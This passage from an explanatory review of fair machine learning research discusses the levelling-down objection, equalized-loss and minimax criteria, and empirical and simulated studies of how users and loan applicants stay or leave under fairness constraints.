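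Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. It holds that less inequality is no improvement if it comes only from making the better-off worse off, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* traces it to Derek Parfit's work in 1995. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to fairness constraints in general. They conclude that harming the better-served group without helping the other group can rarely be justified in practice. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) provides a real-world example in its study of a system that Meta adopted under a legal settlement. The system reduced the differences in who saw ads, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

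Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, propose minimizing the loss of the worst-off group instead. They point out that one can build the best equal-loss model by finding this minimax solution and then raising the error of every better-off group, which is what happens to group b. The minimax rule alone would allow group b any loss up to 10%, because group a, the worst-off, has a loss of 10% regardless. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) avoids this by also minimizing the second-highest loss, which restores the separate thresholds in the illustration.

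The objection is much weaker when one model has to serve everyone, as with a speech recognizer. If the illustration's groups must share a threshold, both have a loss of about 17.7% at θ = 0.5625, and each settles at about 566 users. Compared with the ordinary shared threshold, group a gains 322 users and group b loses about 1,230. That is a large drop for group b, but it does let group a grow. The minimax rule would choose the same threshold, because any move away from it hurts one of the groups.

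Khalili and Zhang returned to this case with Abroshan in *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning* (2023), noting that the 2019 paper gave no efficient way to compute an equalized-loss model. The problem is hard because the difference between two bowl-shaped loss functions need not be bowl-shaped, so standard solvers can't handle the constraint directly. Their algorithm limits one group's loss, finds the model that minimizes the other group's loss within that limit, and adjusts the limit until the two losses are equal. It is guaranteed to find the best equalized-loss model if, among other conditions, each group's loss is no higher than the other's under the model that suits it best. The illustration with a shared threshold meets that condition. When one group has the higher loss even under its own best model, equalizing the losses means levelling down the other group.

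A decision maker who cares about the size of each group as well as its share of users could cap each group's loss instead of equalizing the losses. Diana and colleagues give an algorithm that minimizes average error under such a cap, and Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend similar minimum standards, which they call levelling up. In the retention model, capping a group's loss guarantees the group a minimum size. The separate thresholds in the illustration already satisfy a cap of 10%, and they make group a as large as the model allows, though it is only a third of the users.

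## Do people leave as the model assumes, and what have later researchers made of the paper?

The NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about the paper by Zhang and colleagues. The meta-reviewer who accepted it called its topic important, its approach reasonable and its empirical contribution convincing "despite some caveats". Calling the empirical contribution convincing seems generous, because the simulations used census records and made-up scores, and in both cases the researchers generated the departures with their own equation. In their conclusion, they suggested modelling participation from real-world measurements as future work.

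The limited evidence about real people comes from other research teams. It gives some support to the idea that people leave products such as autocomplete and music recommendation because of prediction errors. In lending, refusals seem to matter more than errors.

### Products that make mistakes

In their 2018 paper, Hashimoto and colleagues tested their retention model on text autocomplete. They trained ten versions of a simple next-word predictor on 366,361 tweets. The versions differed in the share of tweets in African-American English, from 10% to 90%, and in whether training minimized the average loss or used the robust method. They then recruited 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker copied out ten tweets, in either African-American or standard American English, using one version of the predictor. Afterwards the workers rated their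 satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

Hashimoto and colleagues fed the answers into the retention equation because running a live service would have cost too much. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, with only a slight drop for the majority dialect. If new users arrive at the same steady rate, a group that keeps 85% of its users ends up twice as large as one that keeps 70%.

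This supports the idea that people stay with a system that works better for them, but a yes on a survey is only a stated intention. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so the workers did not necessarily belong to the groups they represented. Judging by their comments, users seemed to value help with slang more than help with common words, so the loss minimized in training did not quite match what pleased them. Theorem 2 of the 2019 paper assumes that the two match.

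The best evidence of how people actually behave comes from a commercial music platform. *Stay or Stray*, co-written by Amazon Music staff, used logs of about 410 million interactions between users and items. It found a high correlation between how well recommendations matched users' preferences and whether users left, and people with niche tastes left disproportionately often. The correlation doesn't show that bad recommendations drove them away, since the platform may also have had less music that they liked.

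### A loan game with real money

In *Understanding Decision Subjects’ Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2022) cite the 2019 paper as an example of theory that relies on simulated user behaviour, and set out to supply evidence from real people. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers to play small-business owners who apply to a bank for loans. The software randomly assigned each player a credit score and a group, red or blue.

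Players started with 600 coins and could apply up to ten times. Each application cost 50 coins and each approval paid 100. Players had to apply once but could quit at any time after that. The researchers paid them a bonus of $1.50 for every 500 coins they had left. After each round, players saw how the lender had treated at least 1,000 simulated applicants, broken down by group.

The table shows the approval rates and the average gain or loss per application that follows from them. A high score was 660 or more.

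| Lender and group | Approval, high score | Average result | Approval, low score | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, either group | 70% | +20 coins | 30% | −20 coins |
| Unfair, red | 90% | +40 coins | 40% | −10 coins |
| Unfair, blue | 50% | 0 coins | 20% | −30 coins |

In the first study, with 809 players, the lender's fairness made no significant difference to the average number of applications overall, but the results differed by the player's group. Blue players applied 0.69 fewer times on average under the unfair lender than under the fair one (p = 0.023). Red players applied 0.58 more times under the unfair lender, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.075).

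Blue players' odds were worse both in absolute terms and relative to the other group, so the first study doesn't show which of these made them quit. In a second study, with 636 players, Gemalmaz and Yin gave everyone the fair lender's odds and varied only how the lender treated the other group. Players stayed about equally long whether the other group did better, worse or the same. In the two studies combined, players made about 0.37 more applications for each extra 10 percentage points in their own chance of approval.

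The first study also lets us compare the effects of errors and refusals. If high scorers are the people who deserve loans, the fair lender wrongly refuses 30% of them and wrongly approves 30% of low scorers. If errors of either kind drove people away, high and low scorers should stay equally long. But under the fair lender, players applied about 0.23 more times for each 30-point step in credit score, or roughly 1.4 more times for the average high scorer than for the average low scorer.

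This fits the motive that Zhang and colleagues suggested for loan and job applicants, who may leave when refused. Statistical parity is the fairness criterion that matches this motive, while equalized loss could let one group shrink. Gemalmaz and Yin similarly argue that a group with a lower chance of approval may become under-represented even under a fairness constraint that equalizes something other than approval rates.

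Equal approval rates may not be enough either, because people respond to their own chance of approval rather than their group's average. Suppose each group gets 100 newcomers per step, and each person's chance of staying equals their chance of approval. If everyone in group a has a 50% chance, the group settles at 200 people. If half of group b's newcomers have a 70% chance and the other half have a 30% chance, the group settles at about 238, because the people with a 70% chance accumulate.

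The game provides little evidence about speech recognizers, because players who want the bonus have to care about approval. A low scorer who faces the fair lender loses an average of 20 coins per application. The lender also never changed its rule in response to who remained, so the game tests only how people react to decisions, not the rest of the feedback loop.

### When players can improve their odds

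Gemalmaz and Yin (2024), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, also let players spend 5 coins to try to raise their credit score by one level before applying. They ran three experiments, with 368, 713 and 416 players. In the first, every attempt had a 44% chance of success. The second had two versions, one in which improving got harder as scores rose and one in which it got easier. The third grouped players by their own gender instead of by red and blue, and the unfair lender favoured men.

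The lender's fairness did not reliably change how often people applied in any of the experiments. In the first, players applied 6.2 times on average to the fair lender and 6.6 times to the unfair one. Players did notice the bias, though, as those in the disfavoured group rated the lender as less fair in three of the four set-ups.

Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that the 2024 result differed from the 2022 one because the chance to improve made players think more about earnings and less about fairness. But the disadvantage was also smaller in 2024, when disfavoured players lost 10 percentage points of approval compared with the fair lender, against an average of 15 points in 2022. If each point lost had the same effect as in 2022, a loss of 10 points would reduce the number of applications by only about 0.4.

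The experiments could easily have missed a drop as large as the one in 2022, because the 95% confidence interval for disfavoured players includes a drop of 0.7 applications in all four set-ups. Pooling the four estimates by their precision gives a drop of about 0.1, plus or minus roughly 0.5, so the full 2022 effect is unlikely in these games but a drop of 0.4 is still possible. Players' own prospects still seemed to matter, since those who started with higher scores applied more often in three of the four set-ups.

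Gemalmaz and Yin conclude that equal engagement across groups should not be taken as a sign that a system is fair. This raises a problem for the 2019 paper's method of choosing a fairness criterion, which is to find decisions that keep the groups in proportion to their arrivals. People may stay with a lender they consider unfair because leaving would earn them nothing. Gemalmaz and Yin add that perceived fairness could matter more where several banks compete.

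### Simulated applicants who walk out

Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues reach a more favourable result for ordinary fairness rules in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, an undated workshop paper that cites work from 2025. They simulated 1,000 loan applicants over five steps. Each applicant had ten contacts, eight from the same group, and could see the lender's decisions on those contacts.

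Applicants quit after two refusals in a row if they could repay. Any refused applicant also quit if, among their contacts, the lender was refusing a larger fraction of their own group than of the other group. Applicants whom the lender correctly refused as likely defaulters quit too.

| Rule | Retention gap, step 2 | Retention gap, step 5 | All applicants remaining, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26.6 points | 14.0 points | 15.0% |
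| Statistical parity | 9.4 points | 2.8 points | 18.0% |
| Equal opportunity | 4.2 points | 3.6 points | 22.4% |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | 24.2% |

The last rule requires that an applicant would have the same chance of approval at a chosen future step if they belonged to the other group. Under statistical parity, the group that had stayed longer without a constraint left faster than the other group.

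Without a constraint, the disparity grows between steps 2 and 5, although the gap seems to narrow because few applicants are left. The groups start at about the same size, so the figures imply that 57% of the disadvantaged group and 84% of the other group remain at step 2. By step 5, 8% and 22% remain. The ratio between the groups, which the 2019 paper uses to measure disparity, falls from about 0.68 to 0.36.

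Statistical parity and equal opportunity do better in Dankloff and colleagues' simulation than in the 2019 theorems, mainly because the simulated applicants leave only after refusals. In the error-driven model, by contrast, a correct refusal counts as good service and a wrong approval as bad service. Statistical parity equalizes refusal rates across groups, and equal opportunity, which Dankloff and colleagues define by true positive rates, equalizes refusal rates among people who would repay.

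Dankloff and colleagues also compare each rule with an unconstrained lender, while the 2019 theorems describe how the groups' shares change over time under one rule. A rule could produce a smaller gap than no rule and still let a group's share fall at every step. No newcomers join the simulation, so the population can only shrink.

Dankloff and colleagues write that existing research on long-term fairness mostly assumes a fixed set of participants. Their reference list includes neither the 2019 paper nor the 2018 paper by Hashimoto and colleagues, although both model participants leaving.

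### Recommenders without steady arrivals

Two papers from 2026 drop the constant stream of newcomers that keeps a group from vanishing. In an example from *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, a platform has 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in the other. At each step, a member of the first group has a 40% chance of getting a recommendation and a member of the second has a 50% chance. Users who get none leave, and a newcomer immediately replaces each one. The chance that the newcomer belongs to a group equals that group's current share of users, on the assumption that people join platforms where they find others like themselves.

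Write s for the first group's share. The expected share at the next step is then

0.4s + s(0.5 + 0.1s) = s − 0.1s(1 − s)

The first term represents the members who stay, and the second represents the newcomers who replace everyone who left. The expected share falls at every step and approaches zero. With equal and constant arrivals, the same departure rates would leave the first group with about 45% of the users. The recommendation rates never change in this example, so the arrivals cause the collapse, not worsening decisions.

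In *Stay or Stray*, a user's tendency to return rises after a correct recommendation and falls after a wrong one. A group's return rate therefore climbs towards its maximum if the system is right about the group more than half the time, and drops towards zero if it is right less than half the time. Equal accuracy is unnecessary for equal retention, since a niche group that gets good recommendations 60% of the time eventually returns as reliably as a majority that gets them 90% of the time.

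The system is at risk of losing the niche group when the majority is large enough to pull its accuracy for niche members below one half. The team derives a threshold for the majority's share above which the system moves towards losing the niche group entirely. The threshold is lower when the two groups' features are harder for the system to distinguish. The team also proves that the system can't lose both groups at once, because a model that minimizes its average error must do at least as well as guessing for at least one of them.

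### People who stay and change

Zhang and Mingyan Liu later studied people who stay in the system and change in response to its decisions. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020), Zhang, Tu and colleagues held the groups' shares fixed and tracked the fraction of each group that is qualified, for instance able to repay a loan. They cite the 2019 paper as evidence that static fairness rules can have harmful long-term effects, and describe its users as leaving "uniformly at random". This fits the basic model, in which everyone in a group has the same chance of leaving, regardless of the decision each person receives.

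Write q for a group's qualified fraction, u for the chance that an unqualified member becomes qualified by the next step, and v for the chance that a qualified member remains so. Then

q(t+1) = (1 − q(t)) · u + q(t) · v

If u and v are constant, q settles at u/(1 + u − v). With u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, 50% of the group ends up qualified. In the full model, u and v depend on the lender's threshold, because acceptance and refusal affect people differently. Acceptance may give people a "leg-up", such as money to build a business. If a lower threshold raises u to 0.3, the qualified fraction settles at 60%. Acceptance may also reduce motivation, and if u drops to 0.1, the fraction settles at 33%.

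This is why the same fairness rule can help or harm. The main results concern statistical parity and equal opportunity, in cases where the system has only one possible resting point:

- Suppose the groups have the same score distributions but respond differently to decisions. Both rules reduce the gap in qualification, or at least don't widen it, if the leg-up effect dominates. If the loss of motivation dominates, they can widen the gap and never reduce it.
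- Suppose the groups would have become equally qualified without any rule. If their score distributions differ, imposing either rule creates a gap.
- Suppose the groups respond in the same way, acceptance helps, and unqualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. If accepting a qualified person is valuable enough to the lender, equal opportunity reduces the gap. Statistical parity may reduce it or put the other group behind.

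In both the 2019 and 2020 papers, the effect of a rule depends on how people react to it, but the papers model different reactions. Nobody leaves in the 2020 model, whereas a real applicant who is refused could give up or try to improve, like the players in the 2024 loan game. Zhang and colleagues also had no data on people changing over time. They simulated the changes, starting from real credit and criminal-justice records.

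Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022) studied cheating in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*. In their model, a decision maker announces a threshold, and unqualified people can pay to imitate qualified ones, for example by hiring someone to sit an exam for them. If 70% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people pass, cheating raises an unqualified person's chance of passing by 60 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 60% of what a pass is worth.

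People gain little by cheating when the exam is so easy that almost everyone passes or so hard that almost no one does. A fairness rule moves the groups' thresholds, so it can encourage or discourage cheating. Zhang and colleagues also identify conditions under which a decision maker who fails to anticipate cheating does better with a fairness rule than without one. Their game has a single round, so it does not cover whether people who get caught, or who lose their places to cheaters, come back.
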